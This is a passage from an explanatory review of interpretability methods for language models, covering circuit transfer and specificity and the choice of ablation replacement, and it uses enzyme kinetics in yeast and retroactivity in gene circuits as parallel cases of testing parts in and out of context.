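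Narrow prompts can also identify a component's function correctly. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) used synthetic prompts to find four induction heads in OLMoE, an open language model. Ablating these heads on OpenWebText, at positions where repeating an earlier sequence gives the next token, lowered the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much as ablating randomly chosen heads in the same layers. So these heads do carry out induction on real text, although the test doesn't show what else they do there.

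### Different versions of one task

A circuit also depends on the prompts used to find it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, for example by changing the number of people in a sentence or making active sentences passive. They found a circuit for each variant and tested whether it still reproduced the model's behaviour on another variant of the same task. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

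Some circuits transferred very poorly. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object reproduced 93% of the model's logit difference on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Only the 7 pairs in which transfer failed in both directions are strong evidence of separate mechanisms, because when transfer works in one direction, one circuit may include the other.

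A circuit that scores well on a mixed set of prompts may still combine separate mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition was useless on the box questions, and the circuit for the box questions was nearly useless on addition. Rai and colleagues then searched on an equal mixture of the two and found a single circuit that did well on both, but it was largely the two earlier circuits put together.

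Two circuits can be made of different parts and still compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept a copying task fixed and changed only how common the tokens were. The 75 circuits they extracted from five models differed with token frequency, yet worked about equally well on common and rare tokens. Repeated searches on tokens of the same frequency also returned different circuits. They checked that their method could detect a real difference by using small models they had trained to follow two separate rules.

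These results are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues, who changed the structure of the prompts as well as the vocabulary. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that rewording a task's template alone can change the circuit. A transfer test is needed to tell whether such a change matters.

### Does a circuit belong to its task?

Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) asked whether the same parts recur across examples of a task, and whether those parts matter more to that task than to others. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B.

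For each task they took 1,000 prompts and paired each one with a corrupted version that had a different answer. Patching every component separately would have been slow, so they estimated the effects with a method called EAP-IG. It gives a component the score

(*a*′ − *a*) · *g*,

where *a* and *a*′ are the component's outputs on the normal and corrupted prompts. The vector *g* is the gradient of the right answer's log-probability with respect to that output, averaged over five points on a line between the two prompts. They repeated the work with a second method, RelP, which calculates the gradient differently.

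In the main analysis, the circuit *C*ᵢ for prompt *i* is the top-scoring 10% of components, and the task circuit *S* contains every component that appears in at least half of these circuits. Li and Subramani did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and once with single MLP neurons. They then calculated three quantities, the last two on 200 fresh prompts per task:

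- reuse = the average over prompts of |*S* ∩ *C*ᵢ| / |*C*ᵢ|, the share of each prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit
- necessity = (accuracy without a random control set − accuracy without *S*) / accuracy of the intact model, where the control set matches *S* in size and in types of component
- specificity gap = the drop in accuracy on a task from removing its own circuit − the average drop on that task from removing each of the other five circuits

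Suppose a model scores 90% on addition, 80% with a random set of components removed, and 30% with the addition circuit removed. The circuit's necessity is (80 − 30)/90, or 0.56, which looks high. But if removing another task's circuit leaves addition at 31% on average, addition falls 60 points without its own circuit and 59 without another task's. The specificity gap is then only one point, which means the supposed addition circuit is something that every task needs.

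The results for heads and MLP blocks were close to that example.

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity, zero ablation | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Necessity, mean ablation | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Specificity gap in points, zero ablation | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
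| Specificity gap in points, mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Li and Subramani found that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but hardly any of the neurons recurred across prompts. The main experiments used zero ablation, and the conclusions were the same with mean ablation, using the average over the task's corrupted prompts.

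The choice of search method made more difference. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks and 0.16 for neurons, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped more (0.56).

At least under EAP-IG, the circuits lack specificity because a whole MLP block is a very large component and tends to score highly on every task. The addition circuit included about 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and all 28 in Llama 3.2 3B. Removing nearly every MLP block should ruin almost any task, and Wang and colleagues had already found that GPT-2 small can't do the Mary-and-John task without the blocks after its first layer. Circuits this large also leave too few blocks outside them for a properly matched control, which makes their necessity figures hard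 to interpret. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against treating MLP blocks as parts of a task's circuit than against circuits of attention heads, which Li and Subramani did not test separately. It is still a reason for caution about changing a whole block to edit one behaviour.

Low reuse among neurons is harder to dismiss. A follow-up on Gemma 2 2B, which used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons, suggests a possible reason for it. Removing the 256 features that recurred across Mary-and-John prompts left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top features cut the correct name's probability by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt. A search for components shared across similar prompts may therefore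 find only those that represent the template.

### Testing on the inputs that occur

A claim about what an attention head does in the model has to hold for the activations the head receives when the whole model runs on the text it is actually given, just as a module's tests should cover the inputs its program sends. Testing on Mary-and-John sentences alone is enough only if the claim is limited to those sentences.

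Testing an attention head outside the prompts it was studied on means sampling text without regard to whether it triggers the behaviour in question. OpenWebText was a reasonable choice for GPT-2, which was trained on web pages. For a current assistant, the sample would have to include conversations, code and long sessions of tool use, where a head might do something it rarely does on web pages.

The researcher can then delete everything the component does except its supposed role and measure how much of its effect survives, as McDougall and colleagues did. Running the same deletion on other components shows the score a wrong account would get. Looking only at the inputs that activate the component most would repeat the mistake made with BERT. The equivalent test for a circuit is to remove it and compare the damage to the model's performance on unrelated text with the damage on the circuit's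 own task. Li and Subramani made this comparison among six short-answer tasks, which still differ greatly from ordinary use.

Averaging over a large sample of ordinary text can hide rare behaviour. If a head does something different on one token in a million, its average score will hardly change. To study a rare behaviour, researchers usually have to write prompts that produce it, and then check that the model processes those prompts the same way it processes naturally occurring examples.

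## Enzymes and gene circuits in the test tube and in the cell

Biochemists have rarely been able to measure enzymes, the proteins that speed up a cell's chemical reactions, inside living cells. They usually break the cells open, dilute the contents in a buffer and measure one reaction at a time, which changes both the enzyme's inputs and its surroundings. To find out how much these changes matter, they have built models of whole pathways from test-tube measurements and compared the models with living cells.

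### From one enzyme to a pathway

A rate law gives the speed of a reaction at any concentration of the substances involved. The simplest one for enzymes is the Michaelis–Menten equation:

*v* = *V*max · *S* / (*K*m + *S*)

Here *v* is the rate and *S* is the concentration of the substrate, the substance the enzyme acts on. *V*max is the rate when there is so much substrate that every enzyme molecule is occupied, and *K*m is the substrate concentration that gives half that rate. If *K*m is 1 mM (a thousandth of a mole per litre), the enzyme runs at 20% of *V*max when *S* is 0.25 mM, at 50% when it is 1 mM and at 90% when it is 9 mM.

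*V*max depends on how much enzyme there is. Dividing it by the enzyme's concentration gives *k*cat, the turnover number, which is how many reactions one enzyme molecule completes per second at full speed. In *The Moderately Efficient Enzyme*, a survey of several thousand enzymes, Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues (2011) put the average *k*cat at about 10 per second.

A pathway model links the rate laws through a balance equation for each substance. If one enzyme makes a substance at rate *v*₁ and the next uses it up at rate *v*₂, its concentration changes at the rate *v*₁ − *v*₂. A computer starts from a set of concentrations, calculates every rate, updates the concentrations over a small time step, and repeats. If production eventually equals consumption for every substance, the pathway has reached a steady state.

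### Yeast glycolysis

Teusink, Passarge and colleagues (2000), in *Can yeast glycolysis be understood in terms of in vitro kinetics*, built such a model of glycolysis, the chain of about a dozen reactions yeast uses to turn glucose into ethanol and carbon dioxide. They wanted to know whether the separate measurements were enough, so they set out not to adjust the enzymes' constants until the pathway behaved correctly, as earlier modellers had often done. They measured most of the enzymes in extracts of commercial baker's yeast, under nearly uniform conditions, and took the remaining constants from the literature. They then fed glucose to intact cells of the same yeast and measured the flow through the pathway and the concentrations of the substances in it.

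Their first model left out the side branches that lead to products such as glycerol, because little material flows through them. It never reached a steady state, although the living yeast did. In the model, the first half of the pathway ran about a quarter faster than the second, so fructose 1,6-bisphosphate (FBP), a sugar compound made partway along, piled up without limit.

The bottleneck was pyruvate decarboxylase, an enzyme near the end of the chain. According to its measured rate law, it needed 8 mM of its substrate, pyruvate, to keep up. But without side branches, the combined concentration of pyruvate and several related substances stayed at its starting value of 4.3 mM, so pyruvate could never reach 8 mM.

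Raising the enzyme's *V*max about sixfold fixed the problem, and so did adding the side branches, which removed the limit on pyruvate. Someone who had tried only the first fix might have blamed the enzyme measurement, although the missing branches could also explain the problem. Even with the branches, the model did not closely match the living yeast.

| | Living yeast | Branched model |
|---|---|---|
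| Glucose uptake (mmol per minute per litre of cell water) | 108 | 88 |
| Fructose 6-phosphate (mM) | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| FBP (mM) | 5.51 | 0.60 |
| Phosphoenolpyruvate (mM) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Pyruvate (mM) | 1.85 | 8.52 |
| NADH (mM) | 0.39 | 0.04 |

Teusink and colleagues also had to fix two of the model's branch flows at their measured values and tune three other constants to match the measured glycerol production and the levels of acetaldehyde and ATP, the cell's main energy carrier. None of those three constants belonged to the main chain of enzymes.

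In a whole-pathway model, an error in one enzyme's rate law can distort the concentrations that reach all the others. Teusink and colleagues therefore also tested the enzymes separately. They put the concentrations from living yeast into each rate law and calculated how much they would have to change *V*max to match the measured flow. Half of the enzymes needed a change of less than a factor of two. Pyruvate decarboxylase needed a sixfold increase, and another enzyme a fourfold increase. Alcohol dehydrogenase, which makes the ethanol, was about nine times too active in vitro.

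Alcohol dehydrogenase may behave the same way in the cell as in the test tube, despite that ninefold gap. The enzyme uses NADH, a molecule that carries electrons between reactions, and the calculation assumed that all the NADH in the cell was available to it. Much of it may have been bound to other proteins or shut inside the mitochondria. The in vitro rate law fitted if only a tenth was free, so the error may lie in the assumed amount of available NADH rather than in the enzyme measurement.

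### Two corrections that worked only together

The model did worse on yeast grown under other conditions. Even with newly measured *V*max values, it often failed to reach a steady state, although the real cultures did. *Testing Biochemistry Revisited* (Van Eunen, Kiewiet and colleagues, 2012), by a team that included two of the original modellers, made two changes.

They started by adding known regulation that the first model lacked. Trehalose 6-phosphate, a substance on one of the side branches, limits how much material enters the pathway by slowing hexokinase, the first enzyme to act on glucose inside the cell. FBP helps clear what has already entered by speeding up pyruvate kinase, an enzyme in the second half of the pathway.

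They also remeasured the enzymes. Biochemists usually choose assay conditions that make each enzyme as active as possible, which is sensible for studying how it works but less useful for estimating its speed in a cell. Van Eunen and colleagues used a single medium with roughly the acidity and salts of the cytosol, the fluid inside a yeast cell. In this medium they measured every *V*max and, for glyceraldehyde-3-phosphate dehydrogenase (GAPDH), the other constants too.

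To see which change mattered, they ran the model on one culture with each change alone and then with both, starting from the concentrations measured in the cells. With only the new measurements or only the added regulation, FBP rose continuously to very high levels. With both, the model reached a steady state.

Anyone who had tried either correction alone could reasonably have concluded that it didn't help. Teusink and colleagues had tried adding strong inhibition of hexokinase. It reduced glucose uptake, and they judged it incompatible with their measurements, though they suspected that they had measured too low a capacity for bringing glucose into the cell. Denoising only one of two components in a language model is misleading in the same way when both are needed to produce the effect.

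They had left out the effect of FBP on pyruvate kinase for a different reason. In the one state they studied, FBP already activated the enzyme almost fully, so the effect seemed to make no difference. When van Eunen and colleagues removed it from their improved model, the FBP level hardly changed, but three substances later in the pathway no longer stayed at stable levels.

In the new measurements, GAPDH's *K*m for NAD, the form of the electron carrier that it uses, was 2.84 mM in the cell-like medium, compared with 0.09 mM in the original model. Teusink's yeast contained about 1.2 mM of NAD. If NAD alone limited the enzyme, the simple rate law would give 93% of *V*max with the old *K*m and 30% with the new one.

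The final model matched the measured flows and concentrations fairly closely in four conditions: two growth rates, each before and after four hours without nitrogen. But it relied on choices made to improve the fit. Yeast has two main forms of hexokinase, one five times as sensitive to trehalose 6-phosphate as the other, and nobody knew their proportions in these cultures. Van Eunen and colleagues used whichever sensitivity fitted each condition better. They also measured GAPDH's *K*m for its other substrate as 0.39 mM in one condition and about 1.68 mM in the rest, but used 0.39 mM throughout the main comparison. Most of the remaining *K*m values came from the original model.

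They also fixed the side flows and the concentrations of ATP and several regulators at values measured in living cells. This was partly reconstruction by the standard of Boogerd and colleagues.

A harder test used published measurements of yeast that suddenly received extra glucose. Van Eunen and colleagues raised the glucose in the model from 0.2 to 5 mM and imposed the drop in ATP that experimenters had seen. The model reproduced the rise in FBP and the dip and partial recovery of substances further along the pathway. Two early sugar phosphates followed the right course, but their levels were only a fifth of those measured. Letting the side flows vary could correct those levels, but it spoiled the match for FBP.

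The model's predictions for nitrogen starvation were also mixed. In the faster-growing culture, the flow through most of the pathway fell by 16%, close to the 14% the model predicted. In the slower-growing culture, the flow rose by more than the model predicted, and van Eunen and colleagues did not know why. Even so, the results are good evidence that in vitro measurements can account for much of what this pathway does, provided that the medium resembles the cell and the model includes the main regulatory links. Researchers are less likely to know all the regulatory links in other pathways, because yeast glycolysis is one of the most thoroughly studied pathways in biology.

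### Hundreds of enzymes at once

Pathway models take years of work. A faster method is to divide the flow through a reaction by the amount of enzyme catalyzing it, which gives *k*app, the apparent rate per enzyme molecule in the living cell. Researchers can now measure the amounts of thousands of proteins at once. They usually infer the flows from a computer model of the cell's metabolism, constrained by measurements such as how fast the cells grow and take up nutrients.

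*k*app is not the in vivo version of *k*cat, because an enzyme in a cell rarely runs at full speed. The relation between them is

*k*app = *k*cat · *η*,

where *η* is a number between 0 and 1. It falls when there is too little substrate to keep the enzyme busy, or when the reaction also runs backwards and cancels part of the forward flow.

Suppose an enzyme has a *k*cat of 10 per second in a test tube and a *k*app of 2 per second in a cell. That one value of *k*app can't distinguish between two explanations. The cell may have altered the enzyme so that it can do no more than 2 per second, in which case the in vitro *k*cat is wrong for the cell. Or the enzyme may be unchanged and its substrate may be at a quarter of *K*m, which makes *η* equal to 0.2. The in vitro *k*cat would then be right for the cell, and the enzyme would have spare capacity.

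*Global characterization of in vivo enzyme catalytic rates* (Davidi, Noor and colleagues, 2016) therefore used the highest rate observed for each enzyme in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, since that rate should be the closest to full speed. *In vitro turnover numbers do not reflect in vivo activities* (Chen and Nielsen, 2021) did the same for yeast. *Proteomics and constraint-based modelling reveal enzyme kinetic properties of Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* (Arend, Zimmer and colleagues, 2023) studied a green alga, and *In Vivo Enzyme Catalytic Rates in Formate‐Growing Methanococcus maripaludis* (Mekki, Faquir and colleagues, 2026) studied a methane-producing microbe.

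| Organism | Where the *k*cat values came from | Agreement with the highest rate in cells | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | In vitro measurements | *r*² = 0.62 | Davidi and colleagues |
| Yeast | In vitro measurements | *R*² = 0.28 | Chen and Nielsen |
| Yeast | The same, without enzymes produced in *E. coli* | *R*² = 0.41 | Chen and Nielsen |
| Green alga | Closest available match, often from another species | Rank correlation 0.19 (405 reactions) | Arend and colleagues |
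| Green alga | Measurements on the alga's own enzymes | Rank correlation 0.75 (14 reactions) | Arend and colleagues |
| Methane producer | Machine-learning predictions | *R*² = 0.01 (99 enzymes) | Mekki and colleagues |

The *r*² figures are the share of the variation in one set of values, on a logarithmic scale, that a linear fit to the other set explains. Rank correlation measures only how similar the order of the enzymes is in the two sets, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

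In *E. coli* the two rates typically differed by a factor of 3.5, which is modest for a quantity that varies by several orders of magnitude between enzymes. The match improved when Davidi and colleagues allowed for saturation and backward flow, so at least part of the difference came from *η* rather than a change in the enzymes.

The poorer agreement in yeast may be partly due to how the enzymes were made. Biochemists often insert a yeast gene into *E. coli*, let the bacteria make the enzyme and then purify it. For enzymes produced this way, Chen and Nielsen found no correlation between the rates in vitro and in cells. Yeast attaches small chemical groups to many of its proteins after making them, which can change their activity, and bacteria may not attach the same groups. So some of the in vitro measurements may describe a slightly different form of the enzyme from the one in the yeast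 cell.

Even without those enzymes, the correlation was weaker than in *E. coli*. Rates in yeast also varied more from one growth condition to another and tended to be higher in faster-growing cells, so *η* may account for part of the remaining gap. Uncertainty about the flows seems to matter less. It could have changed fewer than 8% of the estimates by more than a factor of ten, and removing those estimates hardly affected the correlation.

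Most of the *k*cat values for the alga came from other species because few people have measured the alga's own enzymes. The software that Arend and colleagues used searched for the closest relative with a published value, relaxing its criteria until it found one, so many reactions got the same value. Borrowing probably explains much of the poor ranking, since the 14 values measured on the alga itself did far better, though that is a small sample. It does not explain why the in vitro values were too high overall, because the median rate in cells was about 25 times lower than the assigned *k*cat across all the enzymes and about 40 times lower for the alga's own.

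The near-zero correlation for the methane producer is weak evidence about test-tube measurements, because a model trained on other enzymes predicted the *k*cat values from protein sequences. But Mekki and colleagues had data from four growth rates, and *k*app moved closer to the predicted *k*cat as growth became faster. Nutrient supply limited growth in these cultures, so many enzymes were probably short of substrate, which changes *η*.

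A few of the enzymes involved in making methane had a *k*app above their predicted *k*cat. Since *η* can't exceed 1, spare capacity can't explain this. If the estimates of flow and enzyme amount are right, the predicted *k*cat must be too low. Mekki and colleagues suggest that the cause may be oxygen, which quickly damages several of these enzymes during laboratory work.

The size of the discrepancy also depends on the rate law. Dykeman (2025), in *An empirical model of aminoacylation kinetics for E. coli*, modelled the 20 enzymes that attach amino acids to the molecules that deliver them for protein synthesis. An earlier model based on Michaelis–Menten equations required raising *k*cat sevenfold, on average, for most of these enzymes to keep up with growing cells. Dykeman modelled the separate steps of each reaction and had to adjust only a few enzymes, by about twofold. The data and methods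 also differed in other ways, but an apparent conflict between test tube and cell can evidently shrink considerably without remeasuring the enzymes.

Separating *k*cat from *η* directly requires varying the substrate concentration inside the cell. Castaño-Cerezo, Chamas and colleagues (2024) did this in *Combining systems and synthetic biology for in vivo enzymology*, using a bacterial enzyme put into yeast. They engineered strains whose substrate concentrations covered a 167-fold range and measured the reaction rate in each. In the yeast, the enzyme reached half its maximum rate at 19 micromolar, compared with 41 micromolar in vitro. Its *k*cat was about 6 per second, compared with 14 per second in vitro for the corresponding enzyme of a related bacterium.

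A living cell can also slow the delivery of an enzyme's substrate. In *Quantifying enzyme activity in living cells*, Zotter and colleagues followed one enzyme in individual cells and found it less efficient than in vitro. The substrate diffused more slowly than they expected, and simulations indicated that its delivery limited the reaction.

In vitro values remain useful when nothing better is available. Chen and Nielsen predicted protein levels with a model of yeast metabolism, using different sets of enzyme rates. The rates inferred from living cells gave the best predictions, but the in vitro values still did better than assuming the same *k*cat for every enzyme. Rates inferred in one set of cells also seem to apply fairly well to others, at least in *E. coli*. *Kinetic profiling of metabolic specialists demonstrates stability and consistency* (Heckmann, Campeau and colleagues, 2020) found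 that they were robust to gene knockouts.

### When a connection changes the module

In pathway models, a later enzyme can affect an earlier one through the concentrations they share, but standard models of gene circuits often leave out a comparable effect. In these circuits, genes produce proteins called transcription factors, which bind to DNA beside other genes and switch them on or off. Biologists want to study one small group of genes as a module and then connect it to others.

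The next gene receives a signal from a module by binding some of the protein that the module produces. While bound, those molecules cannot take part in reactions in the module that made them. Gyorgy and Del Vecchio (2014), in *Modular Composition of Gene Transcription Networks*, analyse this effect, called retroactivity, in which a downstream module changes the behaviour of the one upstream. Electrical engineers call a similar problem loading. For example, connecting a lamp to a weak battery lowers the battery's voltage.

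Let *X* be the concentration of free protein, *g* the rate at which the module makes it and *δ* the rate constant for its decay. In isolation, *X* changes at the rate

*dX*/*dt* = *g* − *δX*.

Now connect a downstream module with binding sites at concentration *p*, half of which are occupied when *X* equals *k*. The amount of bound protein is *pX*/(*k* + *X*). When *X* rises by a small amount, the bound protein rises by *R* times that amount, where

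*R* = *pk*/(*k* + *X*)².

The module must therefore make 1 + *R* new molecules to add one free molecule, and the equation becomes

*dX*/*dt* = (*g* − *δX*)/(1 + *R*).

This assumes that binding is much faster than production and decay, and that bound protein doesn't decay.

For example, suppose there are 40 nM (nanomolar) of binding sites and *k* is 10 nM. When *X* is also 10 nM, *R* is 400/400, or 1, so the free protein changes at half the speed it would in isolation. When *X* is close to zero, *R* is almost 4 and the protein changes at about a fifth of its isolated speed. When *X* is 90 nM, nearly all the sites are full, *R* is 0.04 and the load barely slows the change.

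In this simple case, the load doesn't change the final level of *X*, because *X* stops changing when *g* equals *δX*, whatever the value of *R*. A researcher who compared only the final levels would therefore miss the large difference between the module's response time in isolation and in context.

Gyorgy and Del Vecchio cite experiments in *E. coli* in which a few-fold difference in the number of gene copies between a module and its downstream target changed the module's response time by more than 40%. In a signalling system they also cite, a similar imbalance between upstream and downstream proteins more than tripled the response time. For modules that depend on timing, the change can be qualitative. In simulations of a genetic clock built from an activator and a repressor, a few extra binding sites for the activator could stop the oscillations, and adding sites for the repressor could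 restart them.

Retroactivity can also mislead researchers trying to work out which genes regulate which. Suppose two proteins compete for the same binding sites. Adding more of the first displaces some of the second, so the free concentration of the second rises even though the first does not regulate it. An experimenter who changed the first protein and measured the second could easily infer a regulatory link that doesn't exist.

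One remedy is to put an insulator between the two modules. Del Vecchio and Jayanthi analyse one based on phosphorylation, in which one enzyme attaches phosphate groups to an intermediate protein and another removes them. The upstream module's output controls how much of this protein carries a phosphate, and the phosphorylated form binds to the downstream sites. The load now slows the intermediate protein's response, but phosphorylation is so much faster than making and breaking down proteins that the delay hardly matters. If the cycle normally settles in one second and the load slows it tenfold, it settles in ten seconds, while the upstream protein may take an hour to change. The insulator must also bind little of the upstream protein, or it will become a load itself.

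Gyorgy and Del Vecchio instead accept the load and calculate its effect. Their equations predict how connected modules will behave from their behaviour in isolation, the way they are connected, and measurable quantities such as the number of binding sites and how tightly they bind. The same equations apply to connections inside a module. A gene that represses itself usually responds faster than one that doesn't, but it can respond more slowly if its protein binds strongly enough to its own control sites. The equations cover only binding between the proteins and sites in the model. Modules in a real cell also compete for shared resources and can slow the cell's growth, so two modules may affect each other even when neither binds the other's proteins.

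## What is put in the place of a removed part: zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

The components after an ablated attention head still read some value in its place, so the head's output is never simply absent, as a protein is when its gene is deleted. A value of zero affects later components just as any other number would. Two people who remove the same head from the same model can therefore get very different results if they choose different replacement values.

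### Five replacements

Let *a*(*x*) be the component's output on an input *x*, and let *F*(*x*, *r*) be the model's output on *x* when the experimenter overwrites the component's output with *r*. The intact model then produces *F*(*x*, *a*(*x*)), and the effect of an ablation is

effect = average over *x* of *D*(*F*(*x*, *r*), *F*(*x*, *a*(*x*))),

where *D* measures how far apart two outputs are. The kinds of ablation differ only in *r*.

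| Ablation | Replacement *r* | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean | The average of *a*(*x*′) over a set of reference inputs *x*′ | Does it matter that the output varies? |
| Resample | *a*(*x*′) for one reference input picked at random | What happens if the component responds to the wrong input? |
| Counterfactual | *a*(*x*\*), where *x*\* is *x* with some detail edited | Does that detail matter through this component? |
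| Optimal | The constant that makes the effect smallest | How well can the model do with a constant here? |

Li and Janson (2024) proposed optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. To find the constant that replaces the removed part, they start from the part's mean activation and adjust it by gradient descent. Counterfactual ablation is the noising form of activation patching.

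It helps to split the output into two terms, as Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) do in *Thinking Sparks!*:

*a*(*x*) = *μ* + *δ*(*x*).

Here *μ* is the average output and *δ*(*x*) is the deviation from it on input *x*. Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation keeps *μ* and removes *δ*(*x*), while resampling keeps *μ* and replaces *δ*(*x*) with another input's deviation.

Some researchers compare the ablated model's outputs with the correct answers instead of with the intact model's outputs. This choice can change which components count as important. A component that makes the outputs noisier without making them worse on average counts as important in a comparison with the intact model, but not in a comparison with the correct answers.

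### A head that writes 9 or 11

Suppose a head writes a single number, 9 on half of the inputs and 11 on the other half, and a later step subtracts 10, so the result is normally −1 or 1. Let *D* be the squared difference.

Zero ablation always makes the result −10, which is 9 too low in one case and 11 too low in the other, so the mean squared change is (81 + 121)/2, or 101. Mean ablation substitutes 10 and makes the result 0, which is off by 1 in both cases, so the mean squared change is 1. Under resampling, the replacement equals the original half the time and differs from it by 2 the other half, so the mean squared change is (0 + 4)/2, or 2.

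For any constant *r*, the mean squared change in this example is

variance + (*μ* − *r*)²,

where the variance is the average of *δ*(*x*)², which is 1. With *r* = 0 the second term is 100, so nearly all of the effect of zero ablation comes from the constant 10, which is the same on every input. The formula is smallest when *r* equals *μ*, which is why mean and optimal ablation agree here. Li and Janson show that they agree in general if *D* is squared distance and the rest of the model is linear in the component's output.

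Resampling gives twice the variance because it removes the right deviation and adds one that belongs to another input. The change is *δ*(*x*′) − *δ*(*x*). The experimenter picks *x*′ independently of *x*, so the cross term in the square of this change averages to zero, leaving the variance of *δ*(*x*′) plus the variance of *δ*(*x*). So if one laboratory gets 2 by resampling and another gets 1 by using the mean, they don't disagree about the head.

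Most of a language model is not linear, though. Suppose the later step subtracts 10 and then squares the answer. The result is 1 whether the head writes 9 or 11.

| Ablation | Mean squared change, later step subtracts 10 | Mean squared change, later step subtracts 10 and squares |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 9,801 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 2 | 0 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0 |

The head's variation doesn't change the squared result, so resampling and optimal ablation show no effect. Mean ablation does show an effect, because the average of a component's normal outputs can be an abnormal output, and here the average is 10, which the head never writes.

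### Missing information and misleading information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model: deletion, in which later components lose information about the input, and spoofing, in which the replacement gives them false information. The false information may make the model process one input as though it were another, or it may conflict with what the other components supply and produce a state that never arose in training.

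One example is a classifier that relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information is missing, the classifier should give each answer a probability of 50%, which is a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, measured by KL divergence. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite. Only the first loss measures the effect of not having the component.

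Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing. Li and Janson prove that its effect is never larger than that of any other replacement chosen independently of the current input, including zero, mean and resample ablation. This is because a random replacement's effect is an average of the effects of different constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest of them. The optimal constant removes just as much information about the input as these other replacements do, so any additional effect they have must come from the values they insert.

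When Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP blocks in turn on the Mary-and-John task, that excess was most of the total.

| Ablation | Average effect (KL divergence) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | |

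For the median component, the effect measured with optimal ablation was 11% of the effect measured with zero ablation, 18% of that with resample ablation, 33% of that with mean ablation and 89% of that with counterfactual ablation. The optimal and counterfactual effects were therefore close for a typical component, but their averages differed by a factor of eight, which suggests that they differed greatly for a few components with large effects.

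Optimal ablation has the lowest effect by construction, so its low figures alone are not evidence in its favour. Better evidence is that it ranks components much as counterfactual ablation does, although counterfactual ablation is also an imperfect measure. By design, optimal ablation does not measure the effect of constant outputs. If a head writes the same vector on every input, its optimal effect is zero even if the model would fail without that vector. The fitted constant may also be a value the component never produces, so it could act through a route the model doesn't normally use.

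Li and Janson consider training models to work with parts missing. Dropout, a training method that sets random activations to zero, trains later components to handle a zero as missing information, so zero ablation would then measure the effect of deleting a component fairly well. But this would mean studying a different model, and probably one that is harder to interpret, since dropout favors spreading the same computation over many components.

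### Which inputs the replacement comes from

Every replacement except zero depends on a choice of reference inputs, and that choice determines what information the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over similar sentences with other names, which kept whatever the head conveyed about the wording. Averaging over random web text would have removed that too. A head that only indicated that a name should come next would therefore look useless under the first average and could look essential under the second.

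Taking the replacement from a matched counterfactual prompt removes even less information. In another common test, GPT-2 completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Researchers change the first year to 1801, which makes almost any ending valid, and use the component's value on that prompt as the replacement. Li and Janson point out that someone has to invent a suitable edit for each task, and some tasks may not have one. They add that the edited prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement may still carry useful information about the input.

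Even an average can leak information about the prompt. Li and Janson averaged separately at each token position. If only one prompt is long enough to reach the last position, the average there is that prompt's own value, so they pooled the later positions.

Experimenters can also choose reference inputs to find out what a component conveys. Guo, Du and Chen (2026) did this in *Beyond Importance* for factual prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", which have a subject (Yahoo! Tech) and a relation (ownership). They replaced the last-token output of one attention layer or MLP block in GPT-2 small with that component's output from another prompt. Their score is the mean squared change in the logit difference, divided by twice the variance of the logit difference across prompts.

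For the first MLP block, the score was 0.214 when the other prompt differed in both subject and relation. It fell to 0.172 when the two prompts shared a subject and to 0.081 when they shared a relation, so most of what mattered in this block's output concerned the relation. Attention layer 9 showed the opposite pattern. Its score fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared a subject and hardly changed when they shared a relation.

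Guo and colleagues also took replacements from a different task. For the first MLP block, outputs from Mary-and-John sentences did about as much damage as outputs from other factual prompts (0.196 and 0.181). For attention layer 9, the Mary-and-John outputs did almost twice as much damage as the factual ones (0.083 and 0.044). Two of the name movers are in that layer, so the replacement was probably promoting a person's name in an unrelated factual prompt.

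Causal scrubbing uses the choice of reference inputs to test a whole explanation. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) start from a hypothesis about what information each part of a model carries. The hypothesis implies that activations from certain inputs are interchangeable, so the researcher swaps them and checks whether the model's behavior changes.

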